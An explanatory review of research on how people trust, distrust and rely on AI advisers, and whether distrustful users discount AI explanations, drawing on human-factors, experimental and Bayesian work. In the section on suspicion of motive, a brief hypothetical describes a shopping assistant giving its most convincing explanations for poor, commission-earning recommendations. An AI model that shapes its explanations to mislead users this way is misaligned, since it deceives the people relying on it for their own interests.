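# Why users discount explanations from AI systems they distrust, and how trust is repaired after AI failures

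## What do trust, distrust and reliance mean when the other party is a machine?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is studied in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines. Researchers in this field first studied trust in autopilots, plant controllers and warning alarms, then turned to AI advisers as programs began to recommend diagnoses, loan decisions and answers to everyday questions. Such advice is often right but sometimes wrong, so people gain most from it when they can tell which it is. One popular way to help them is to have the system give reasons for its answers. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence that these explanations raise trust as mixed and inconclusive, although many developers of "explainable AI" have assumed that they do. Users who already distrust a system are a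 hard case because the reasons come from the source they doubt.

A hypothetical student revising for a biology exam asks a chatbot whether 50 or 5000 is bigger, and it answers 50. She stops believing it. Later she asks how many bases (the units of information in DNA) it takes to encode one amino acid. She thinks the answer is four. The chatbot correctly answers three and soundly explains that DNA has four kinds of base, so pairs give only 16 combinations, too few for 20 amino acids, while triplets give 64. She skims the explanation and writes down her original answer of four.

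Both questions come from experiments. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) showed people a video of a chatbot making the mistake about 50 and 5000. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) asked the DNA question to laypeople who had an AI assistant available.

### An attitude and an act

The student's trust fell, and she rejected an answer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of trust in autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, provides the standard distinction between trust and reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the user then does, such as taking the advice or leaving the task to the machine. In this account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes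 an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow.

Circumstances often prevent people from relying on a machine they trust. An operator may trust a controller and mean to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. In the plant-control experiments that Lee and See reviewed, operators tended to choose manual control when they had little trust in the machine and a lot of confidence in themselves. People may also rely on someone they don't trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice available.

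Trust partly predicts reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 written cases, first alone and then with a suggestion from a simulated assistant. After each case the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the assistant's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers did not assign levels of trust, so other factors, such as a doctor's confidence in her own judgement, could explain some of these differences. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors per condition.

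### Distrust and low trust

The student now expects bad answers, which is more than a lack of trust. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have low trust in it, meaning only that she expects no particular benefit. Visser and colleagues take this distinction from the organisational researchers Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, who argued in 1998 that low trust is an absence of hope and confidence, while distrust is the presence of wariness and suspicion. A person can therefore trust and distrust the same party at once, as a firm does when it enters a joint venture but audits its partner every quarter.

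Trust and distrust may be partly separate, rather than opposite ends of one scale as an older view holds. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who each watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. After each video, they filled in a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury had published in 2000 as a measure of a single quantity. A statistical model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted the answers better than a model with one score, though it still missed the usual threshold on one index of fit. The two scores were strongly but not perfectly opposed, with a correlation of −0.70. Positive feelings correlated much more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

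The five distrust items are the only negatively worded ones. People tend to answer negatively worded items similarly whatever their content, so the wording may explain part of the split between trust and distrust. Two dimensions still look more likely than one, but this is not settled.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See grouped the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and skill at the task. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it for that. Lee and See modelled the scheme on trust between people, where the matching qualities are ability, integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts) and benevolence (meaning well by them). Purpose and benevolence match least closely because a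 machine has no intentions of its own, though it reflects those of its designers, and people readily attribute motives to software that talks.

Users infer one of these grounds from another. The student judged the program's process from its performance, concluding from one bad output that a program that gets 50 and 5000 the wrong way round can't be very sophisticated. In an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which Lee and See describe, operators rated their trust on all three grounds, and whether there was a fault affected the process rating most. Trust based on several grounds also tends to last better than trust based on one. New users' trust is therefore more fragile, because they have no record of performance to go by and may be relying largely on the system's stated purpose.

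Trust is "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the system barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The student's trust had little specificity, since the chatbot lost its credibility on genetics after an error about numbers. Plant operators' trust was more specific, since a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in others that worked independently of it. But those controllers were visibly separate, whereas a chatbot answers every question through the same text box, so users have little way to tell which of its abilities share a weakness.

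Low trust can also sustain itself, because users who do not trust a system tend not to use it and so see little of how it performs. Lee and See offered this as one reason operators' trust did not fully recover after a controller became more reliable.

### Misuse, disuse and how to count them

The usual terms for errors in relying on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined misuse as over-reliance and disuse as neglect or underuse. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Lee and See described examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See linked misuse to trust that exceeds a system's capability and disuse to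 trust that falls short of it. They called the shortfall "distrust", a looser use of the word than Lewicki's, since a user can underrate a system without expecting it to fail or mislead.

For AI advice, researchers turn the same two errors into rates:

Over-reliance = wrong recommendations that the user follows ÷ all wrong recommendations

Under-reliance = right recommendations that the user rejects ÷ all right recommendations

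Appropriate reliance means keeping both low. A user who accepts everything has no under-reliance and total over-reliance, so neither figure means much alone.

Many studies count only the cases in which the user first disagreed with the system. Participants answer alone, see the system's advice, and can then revise their answer. Schemmer and colleagues explain that if the user and the system chose the same answer from the start, nobody can tell from the final answer whether the user relied on the system or on herself. It also matters morally whether the advice led someone into a mistake or confirmed one she had already made. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise counts only cases of initial disagreement.

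The choice can change how a user is judged. Suppose someone answers 30 two-option questions with advice that is right on 21 and wrong on 9. When the advice is right, her initial answer matches it on 15 questions, and she switches to it on 2 of the other 6. When the advice is wrong, her initial answer matches it on 3 questions, and she switches to it on 2 of the other 6. She keeps her initial answer whenever it matches the advice.

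| Cases counted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Only first disagreements | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

She looks too compliant across all cases but too stubborn when only the disagreements are counted. Her score is 21 out of 30 both before and after the advice, so accuracy alone would suggest that the advice had no effect. The disagreements are more useful for studying distrust, because an explanation can change someone's mind only when they disagree with the AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

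Schemmer and colleagues measure the same behaviour by counting correct decisions instead of errors. Their "relative AI reliance" is how often users switch to the AI's advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often users keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. In the example these are 33% and 67%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used this approach and ten used the older over- and under-reliance rates. Twenty of the 22 collected a first answer before showing the advice, which helps measurement but differs from much everyday use, in which people often ask the chatbot before they have an answer of their own.

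A deeper objection comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The two rates judge each decision by how it turned out, which the user could not know at the time. Take 100 disagreements on two-option questions in which the system is right 80 times, and suppose nothing on the screen helps the user to spot the other 20. Her best policy is to follow the system every time, yet that policy scores 100% over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead define a level of reliance,

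γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ user's own),

and compare it with the γ of an ideally rational person who has the same information. A user above that benchmark over-relies; one below it under-relies. They then divide the user's losses into two parts, the loss from following the system too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

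The objection is a good one. It is fair to expect users to follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong only if they have some way to tell the two situations apart. Sometimes an explanation gives them one. For example, the student could have checked the sum about triplets on paper, whatever she thought of the chatbot.

### Three things called "explanation"

The word "explanation" covers several kinds of statement, and results for one need not hold for another. Most experiments concern reasons for a particular answer, which the technical literature calls local explanations, such as the argument about triplets or a display of the words that weighed most in classifying a document. These help a user judge that answer. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for example that a chatbot composes text from patterns in its training data and can make arithmetic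 mistakes. If the user believes it, she can learn from it where errors are likely, which can make her trust more specific. A third kind is given after a failure, such as an account of why the system got 50 and 5000 wrong, and can help her judge whether the error will recur. Any of these can be false, and Raees and Papangelis note that explanations may oversimplify or misstate what produced an output, even a correct one.

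It also matters what a user thinks caused a failure. The student blamed the mistake on a lack of ability, which makes it a competence failure. If she had blamed it on dishonesty or disregard for accepted rules, it would have been an integrity failure. Experimenters have extended this distinction from human relationships to machines.

### Why measures of trust disagree

Scharowski and colleagues cite one estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it by questionnaire, and another that more than half of publications alter the wording of the validated questionnaires they borrow. Researchers rarely check that the altered version still works. The most common questionnaire dates from 2000 and has 12 items. Many researchers who use it reverse the scores on the five distrust items and average all twelve into one number, which discards the difference between a user who expects little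 and a user who expects harm. Other questionnaires divide trust differently. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) separated cognitive trust from affective (emotional) trust and found that the cognitive score was more closely related to general trust.

Single ratings are cruder, and Scharowski and colleagues advise against using them for something as complex as trust. But single ratings are quick to collect, so Srinivasan and Thomason could ask for one after each of 30 cases and track how trust changed. That would be hard to do with a twelve-item questionnaire.

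Some studies measure trust through behaviour instead of self-report. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tracks how often participants agree with the system and how often they switch to its answer after disagreeing. Strictly, these are measures of reliance, and people may also switch because they are unsure of themselves, short of time, or unwilling to work out the answer.

A study can find that trust rose while reliance stayed the same, or the reverse, without any error in its methods, because a questionnaire at the end of a session captures a general impression, while reliance happens one decision at a time. Neither a trust rating nor a measure of reliance shows on its own whether the reliance was appropriate. A user who rates their trust at 7 out of 10 could be following the system on the seven questions it gets right, or on seven questions picked at random.

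## Do people discount explanations from a system they distrust?

The student who skimmed the chatbot's argument about triplets may have discounted it, that is, given it less weight because of its source. But she might have skimmed the same argument in a textbook, or rejected the chatbot's answer without forming any view of the reasons for it. To show discounting, a researcher has to measure the weight people give to the explanation separately from the weight they give to the answer, and compare people who differ only in their trust.

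An experimenter could do this by showing half the participants a system's mistakes and the other half its successes. Everyone then sees the same correct answers, some with an explanation and some without. Suppose the trusting participants accept 70% of the bare answers and 85% of the explained ones, while the distrusting participants accept 40% and 45%. Then

Discounting = (85 − 70) − (45 − 40) = 10 percentage points

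The explanation adds 15 points for people who trust the system and only 5 for people who don't. The larger gap, between 70% and 40%, comes from distrust of the answers, and it could exist even if explanations worked equally well on everyone.

Research on how people treat a machine's answers, as distinct from its explanations, goes back to the 1950s. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) reviews many studies in which people gave a machine's advice less weight than a person's, even when they knew the machine was more accurate, and several newer ones in which people preferred the machine's advice. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study, who rejected more correct diagnoses when their trust was low, were also rejecting answers. Three studies bear on explanations, but none assigns distrust at random, so none can show on its own that distrust makes people discount an explanation.

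### Learning from explanations in an investment game

Bauer and colleagues had 607 online participants play a game for real money. Players started each round with 10 units and decided whether to keep them or invest them with a borrower. If they invested, they ended with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower did not. The borrowers were real people whose choices the researchers had collected in an earlier study. Players saw ten facts about each one, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the borrower was and whether the borrower had older siblings.

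Participants first made ten decisions alone, then 20 more with an AI system that predicted whether each borrower would repay. The system showed 306 participants only its prediction. The other 301 also saw an explanation, with a coloured bar for each trait. A green bar meant that the trait counted towards repayment, a red bar meant that it counted against, and a longer bar meant that it counted more. The bars showed weights calculated with LIME, a common technique that creates many slightly altered versions of a borrower, records the AI's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

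At the end, participants assessed the original ten borrowers again, in a new order and without the AI. They did not find out how any decision had turned out until the experiment was over, so they could not learn from the results. If the people who had seen the bars now weighed the traits differently, and the people who had seen only predictions did not, the explanations had probably changed the first group's beliefs.

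Participants began by treating agreeableness as the most important trait, but the bars in the system's explanation marked it as having almost no importance. While the bars were on screen, the effect of agreeableness on the chance of investing fell from 8.4 percentage points per standard deviation to 0.8. It returned to its old level once the bars were gone. Participants still gave some extra weight to competitiveness and patience, which the bars had marked as important.

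To measure trust, the researchers asked participants after every ten assisted rounds to guess what share of the AI's predictions had been right. They split participants at the median guess of 75%, calling those at or above it "trusting" and the rest "non-trusting". Each figure below is the change in a trait's effect on the chance of investing between the first and last rounds, in percentage points per standard deviation.

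| Trait and group | Saw explanations | Saw predictions only | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness, trusting | −9.1 | −0.8 | −8.0 |
| Competitiveness, non-trusting | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Patience, trusting | +5.3 | +1.1 | +4.2 |
| Patience, non-trusting | −1.7 | −4.0 | +2.3 |

(The last column comes from a joint estimate, so it differs slightly from simple subtraction.)

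The competitiveness rows look very much like discounting. Both halves saw the same kind of bars from the same AI, but only the trusting half came to see competitive borrowers as a worse risk than before. Bauer and colleagues concluded that trust in a system's accuracy is "an important prerequisite" for learning from its explanations.

That is too strong. The regressions were run separately for each half, and finding an effect in one half but not the other does not establish that the halves differ. The published estimates allow a rough test. For competitiveness, the two effects are 7.7 points apart. Because they come from different people, the standard error of the gap is √(3.2² + 3.6²), or about 4.8 points. The gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 2. For patience, it is only half a standard error. The explanations did push the non-trusting half in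 the expected direction on patience, but this is easy to miss because non-trusting participants without explanations had come to care less about it. Without the prediction-only group, the halves differ more clearly (2.4 standard errors for competitiveness), but that comparison no longer controls for other changes between the first and last rounds.

The label "non-trusting" is also too strong. The AI was right about 69.8% of these borrowers, so a participant who guessed 70% was almost exactly right but was still placed in the non-trusting half. Participants earned a bonus for any guess within 20 percentage points of the true figure, so they had little reason to choose carefully between 70% and 80%. The split compares people with high expectations to people with moderate ones, and the non-trusting half probably includes few who expected the AI to fail or mislead them.

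The researchers also did not assign trust. They asked for the guesses after participants had seen ten or more explanations. A player who already thought that competitive people make poor borrowers might see long red bars beside competitiveness, decide that the AI is reliable, and keep avoiding competitive borrowers. Her existing agreement with the AI would then explain both her trust and her apparent learning.

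While the bars were visible, the non-trusting half followed the AI's overall prediction less often than the trusting half and kept giving weight to agreeableness, contrary to what the bars showed. They weighed the other traits much as trusting participants did. So lower trust did not stop people from using the explanations in front of them. If it had any effect, it made them hold on to a strong belief that the explanations contradicted, and made them less likely to retain the rest of what the explanations showed.

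Participants who distrusted the AI may not have lost anything by discounting its explanations. Participants who saw explanations chose the more profitable option 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. Those who saw explanations also overrode the AI more often (27.8% of the time, compared with 22.6%), though always following it would have been right 69.3% of the time. Relying on the explanations was a poor policy for the group as a whole, though it may have affected the half who trusted the AI differently.

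The journal version of *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) added a second study with 153 property experts. The working paper's abstract had given trust "an important moderating role", but the journal abstract does not mention trust and instead stresses confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. The journal version also does not interpret the results for four traits, because before the AI appeared those traits had clearly influenced only one of the two groups. One of the four is gender, the third trait on which the trusting half had seemed to learn from the bars in the working paper. That leaves the working paper's results for competitiveness and, more weakly, patience, which suggest a trust effect but do not establish a causal one.

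### Explanations or source documents

Participants in the investment game could not check whether the bars were right, but those in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) could check the AI's answers. The 208 online participants each assessed eight factual claims, such as whether a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One randomly assigned group also read the reasons for the verdict, another read the reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. Everyone could click to open the two documents on which the system had based its verdict.

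For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, and ticked the kinds of information they had used to make that choice. The researchers picked the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong. A questionnaire at the end measured participants' trust in the system.

People with higher trust scores followed the verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425), ticked the explanation more often (0.26) and ticked the documents less often (−0.29). This is consistent with doubtful users setting aside a system's own account and going to the sources. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". However, the relationships are weak. Differences in trust account for about 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% of the variation in the use of documents.

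The influence could also run the other way, with checking lowering trust. Another participant said that the AI seemed less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the documents. Half the verdicts were wrong, so anyone who read the documents carefully would find good reason to doubt the AI and would report lower trust in the questionnaire at the end. Both effects probably occurred, and a single trust score taken after the task cannot separate them.

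A tick is also hard to interpret. Someone could read an explanation closely, find a flaw in it, reject the verdict and tick only "evidence", even though they had judged the explanation on its content rather than discounted it. Some participants did say that reading the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Overall, participants ticked the explanation more often when the AI was right (55.5% of the time) than when it was wrong (48.1%), so the explanation's quality seems to have mattered a little. The correlation of 0.26 also covers all 208 participants, although a third of them had no real explanation to use.

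Access to the documents may have mattered more than trust. People can ignore an explanation because they have better material to read, even if they don't distrust the system. In an early trial of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether each claim was true, and found that they often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To draw attention back to the system, the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict and added a five-minute time limit. Even so, 64% of participants in the main study opened both documents for every claim.

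The random groups give firmer results, but on a different question. Participants without an explanation were more likely to open every document (83%, against 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations), so people seem to have used the written explanations partly in place of the documents. Explanations did not detectably change how often people used the verdicts (51.8% and 57.8% with explanations, 54.2% without), and chance could easily produce that spread. Discounting is hard to test if an explanation barely moves the average participant, because there is little effect for distrust to reduce.

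In one passage, the paper reports a clear positive correlation between trust and following the AI across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). It does not reconcile these results. Negative correlations within groups can combine into a positive one if the groups' averages differ widely, but these groups did not differ detectably in trust and followed the AI at similar rates. The most likely cause is a mistake in coding or reporting. Until someone reanalyses the data, it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of any correlation in that passage.

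Sun (2026), a co-author of the study, reports it again in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, with the same correlations, including the conflicting ones. But the thesis describes the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance" instead of trust. The change makes sense, because the questionnaire asks about intentions as well as beliefs, and Lee and See place intention between the attitude of trust and the act of relying. It also makes the finding less interesting. People who say they would rely on an AI system also report using its explanations more and checking the documents less, and these answers describe nearly the same habit. Sun adds that participants relied less on the AI's advice, and felt more confident in their decisions, when they used the documents. This finding is also about checking, and doesn't show how distrust affects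 the way people treat an explanation.

### The same argument under different labels

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond to the source of a comment or to its content by changing only the stated source. In the study, 505 US adults each read 32 comments on news stories and rated the logical accuracy of each from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. In one of these, the writer argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal for a long time, so people should stick to the tradition. The researchers randomly told participants that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or told them nothing about the author. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

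| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None given | 2.40 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, with an overall average of 3.84.

The 0.82-point gap between the "human" and "AI" rows probably comes from people rating comments higher under the human label, not lower under the AI label. Fallacious comments with no label scored 2.40, slightly below the same comments labelled as AI and almost a full point below those labelled as human. Participants in the two groups with a human as the main author also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests that they read less critically. An exploratory analysis points to the same conclusion. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished,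 and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse, and they were lenient only when they thought the ideas were human.

If people gave reasons less weight because an AI offered them, sound comments should have scored lower under the AI label, but they did not. Participants who thought an AI had written the comments were also much better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Taking 3.84 as the score for sound comments, the gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.3 points under the AI label and 0.5 under the human label.

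The unlabelled comments may not be a neutral baseline, because many readers may have suspected an AI wrote them and rated them lower. That could account for some of the difference on fallacious comments. But there is still no sign of a penalty on sound comments, which did no better under the human label than under any other.

The experiment differs from the case of the student and her chatbot in several ways. Nahar and colleagues assigned the label at random, but not distrust. "AI" names a whole category, and participants had not just watched a particular system fail. The comments were opinions about the news, so nobody had to decide whether to follow an answer that the reasons supported. Participants had also read a short introduction to logical fallacies and knew that their task was to rate logic, which are favourable conditions for judging an argument on its merits. The student skimmed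 the chatbot's explanation because nothing obliged her to read it, and a study that pays people to assess every comment would not detect that kind of discounting.

Other studies do find that people penalize work labeled as AI-generated or AI-assisted, but the effect varies. Nahar and colleagues cite several in which readers rated writing and news lower because AI was involved, and others in which people making decisions relied on AI or even preferred it, especially when they thought it was more capable.

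### How strong and how general is the finding?

Modest evidence suggests that people who expect less of an AI system make less lasting use of its explanations. Two studies found this pattern using different tasks, kinds of explanation and measures of trust. Neither shows that low trust is the cause, and both measured trust after participants had seen the explanations. The one experiment that randomly varied the source found that people gave sound arguments no less weight when they were attributed to an AI. This is evidence against a general penalty on AI reasoning, but people may still discount a particular system they have learned to doubt.

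Distrustful users probably still discount explanations in some settings. Research on advice, which Bauer and colleagues cite, finds that people hold less firmly to their prior beliefs when they think an adviser is an expert. It would be odd if this applied to an adviser's conclusions but never to the reasons for them. The size of the effect is unknown, however, and it may not persist when users read the explanation properly, since the non-trusting investors used most of the bars while they could see them.

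Most of the evidence comes from paid online participants in single sessions with little at stake. More seriously, none of the three experiments first had people experience a failure by the system. They used moderate expectations, a low score on a trust questionnaire and the word "AI" as proxies for distrust. None of these is the same as the wariness of someone who has just seen a chatbot claim that 50 is bigger than 5000. General attitudes to AI, which may also affect how people receive an apology after a failure, are distinct from both the proxies and this wariness.

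A direct test would give randomly chosen participants a bad experience with the system, then show everyone the same answers with and without reasons, sometimes attributing the reasons to a person. That attribution matters because distrustful participants might have started reading everything more carefully, whatever its source. They would be discounting the system's explanations if they gave a sound one less weight than the same words from a person, and trusting participants did not. Experiments that offer extra explanations when trust is low, such as Srinivasan and Thomason's, test the more practical question of whether explanations can still influence distrustful users.

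## Why would the same explanation count for less from a distrusted source?

The student had several possible reasons for giving the chatbot's argument about triplets little weight. She may have thought that such an unreliable program could produce a plausible argument for anything, or suspected that it was trying to mislead her. She may have read the argument mainly for signs that her own answer, four, was right, or barely read it. The remedies differ because reassurance about a company's motives would not help someone who skipped the explanation.

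### What an unreliable source's explanation is worth

A sound-looking explanation is evidence for an answer only if the system produces such explanations more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

New odds = old odds × P(explanation | answer right) ÷ P(explanation | answer wrong)

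The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003) used the theorem to work out how far to believe witnesses who may be unreliable. The psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, applied it to everyday arguments. Someone who is unsure about a source has to average over the two possibilities. If r is the user's confidence that the system is reliable, then

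P(explanation | right) = r × P(explanation | right, reliable) + (1 − r) × P(explanation | right, unreliable)

and a matching line holds for wrong answers.

In a made-up example, a reliable system gives a sound-looking explanation 90% of the time when its answer is right and 20% of the time when its answer is wrong. An unreliable system gives one 80% of the time whether its answer is right or wrong, so its sound-looking explanations are no evidence that the answer is right. One user of each system starts at even odds that the answer is right, then sees a sound-looking explanation.

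| Confidence that the system is reliable | P(explanation) if right | P(explanation) if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.26 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 50% |

The user who is 90% sure of the system gains 27 points from the explanation, and the user who is 20% sure gains 5. Both drew the right conclusion from the same explanation, given what they believed about the source.

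Better explanations do little for the doubtful user. If the reliable system's explanations always looked sound when the answer was right and never when it was wrong, the trusting user would reach 92%, but the doubtful one only 57%, because she would still think she was probably dealing with the unreliable system. Hahn and colleagues describe this as a levelling-off, in which increasingly strong evidence from a partly reliable source can move a belief only so far.

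The example assumes that both users start at even odds on the answer. In practice, a user who doubts the system will usually think its answer less likely to be right before she reads any reasons. Holding the starting odds fixed separates the weight she gives the explanation from the weight she gives the answer. It also matters because comparing gains in percentage points can hide discounting when one group starts near the top of the scale. A trusting user who starts at 95% would rise only to about 98%, a smaller gain in points than the doubtful user's, although she gives the explanation far more weight.

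The figures also depend on the assumption that an unreliable system's explanations carry no information. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares the leading models of this kind and finds subtle differences in their assumptions and behavior.

Distrust of a system doesn't weaken evidence that the user can check herself. Suppose she opens a document and finds that it supports the chatbot's answer, and such documents support right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. Her confidence in the answer rises from 50% to 82%, whatever she thinks of the chatbot that pointed her to the document. The student could have checked the arithmetic about triplets herself, but she would have needed a textbook for the facts about DNA and amino acids, so the strength of the argument still depended partly on its source.

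Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason this way in two experiments, both with human sources. In one, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment that found no side effects or fifty, and had read about the evidence either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Both the amount of evidence and the source affected the ratings, and extra evidence raised them more when it came from *Science*, as the theory predicts.

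The other experiment fits the simplest Bayesian account less well. Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink called Fizz would give them energy, before and after reading an argument from a consumer watchdog or from the same junk email address. An argument that relied on endorsements by sports stars was more persuasive when it came from the watchdog. But an argument full of figures, including test results for athletes' speed and endurance, was about as persuasive from either source. Readers could not check those figures, so on that account they should have doubted them as much as they doubted the email. Hahn and colleagues point out that the differences they found are compatible with their model, in which the gap between sources can narrow when an argument is very strong. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.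 Another possibility is that specific numbers impress people more than they should.

### Suspicion of motive

An unreliable system's explanations are uninformative in the example, but a dishonest system's explanations can count against its answers, because it may produce its best explanations for its worst answers. A shopping assistant might, for instance, give a sound-looking explanation for 80% of its good recommendations and 95% of its poor ones, because the poor ones earn its owner more commission. A user who knows this and initially thinks a recommendation is as likely to be good as poor should put the chance that it is good at 46% after reading a sound-looking explanation.

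In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against being misinformed. Listeners want true information, but speakers benefit from saying whatever has the effect they want, whether or not it is true. A good informant therefore has to be competent and benevolent, and they think the risk of deception, more than the risk of honest error, makes vigilance indispensable. They distinguish vigilance from distrust. People walking through a crowd watch one another without expecting a collision, and listeners can similarly monitor a speaker while mostly believing what they hear.

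People can be vigilant about who makes a claim or about the claim itself. A listener can believe a logical proof even from a liar, because she can see that the conclusion follows from the premises. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people give arguments largely because a speaker who expects to be doubted can start from premises the listener already accepts and let her draw the conclusion herself. On this view, an explanation can persuade someone who will not take the speaker's word, but it fails when she must also take the premises on trust.

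Distrust may also change what comes to mind. In *Encoding under Trust and Distrust*, Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) showed people single words alongside cues that signalled trust or distrust, then tested which related words they recognised more easily. According to the same researchers' summary in *The value of distrust* (2008), "dark" brought "night" to mind under trust and "light" under distrust. The effect appeared even when the distrust had nothing to do with the word and people had no chance to prepare a response. If something similar happens with explanations, a suspicious student who reads "three bases" would think of four, or two, and of reasons why three might be wrong. Neither paper tested this, and it goes well beyond reactions to single words.

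This habit can be useful. In the 2008 experiments, people in a state of distrust were better at discovering unusual rules, while people in a state of trust did better with ordinary ones. A user who spontaneously considers alternatives should be more likely to catch a wrong answer, but also more likely to doubt a right one.

It is unclear how far this applies to the student, whose chatbot merely looked incompetent. Schul and colleagues describe distrust as a response to the possibility that someone intends to mislead, and contrast it with the uncertainty of playing a slot machine. The student's doubt seems closer to the uncertainty of the slot machine. But users may suspect the motives of the company behind a chatbot, most likely when an explanation could help the company sell something or defend its interests.

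### Reading in line with existing beliefs

Confirmation bias could lead users to discount a system's explanations even if they have no settled theory about its reliability or motives. Someone with a low opinion of a system may look for flaws in its explanations and overlook their strengths, so each new explanation seems to justify that opinion.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004, *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*) found evidence of this kind of bias in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Respondents who were clearly for or against it interpreted good and bad events in line with their views. For people in the middle, bad events affected trust more than good ones. Eiser and White (2006, *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*) likewise propose that people trust news more when it agrees with their attitudes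 and find ways to discount the rest.

These studies cover how people respond to news about an institution. An explanation, by contrast, comes from the source itself, usually with an answer that the user may have her own view about. The student could be biased against the chatbot or in favour of the number four. Bauer and colleagues may have observed the second kind of bias, which doesn't require distrust, when their investors kept giving weight to agreeableness even though the bars contradicted them.

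People can also easily mistake sound reasoning for bias. Using the earlier made-up numbers, suppose a user is 90% confident that the system is reliable but gives its latest answer a 20% chance of being right. A reliable system would then produce a sound-looking explanation 34% of the time, and an unreliable one 80% of the time. Seeing such an explanation should lower her confidence in the system from 90% to 79%. Another user, who gave the same answer a 90% chance of being right, should stay at 90%. Their views of the system now differ, although they read the same explanation and neither is biased. Bovens and Hartmann's models allow inferences from what a source claims to how reliable it is.

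One way to distinguish Bayesian reasoning from confirmation bias is to show two groups the same 20 answers and explanations, with the errors early for one group and late for the other. If users reason as Bayesians and assume that the system is not changing, both groups should end up with the same opinion of it. Under confirmation bias, the group with early errors should end up with the lower opinion, because those errors affect how users interpret everything that follows.

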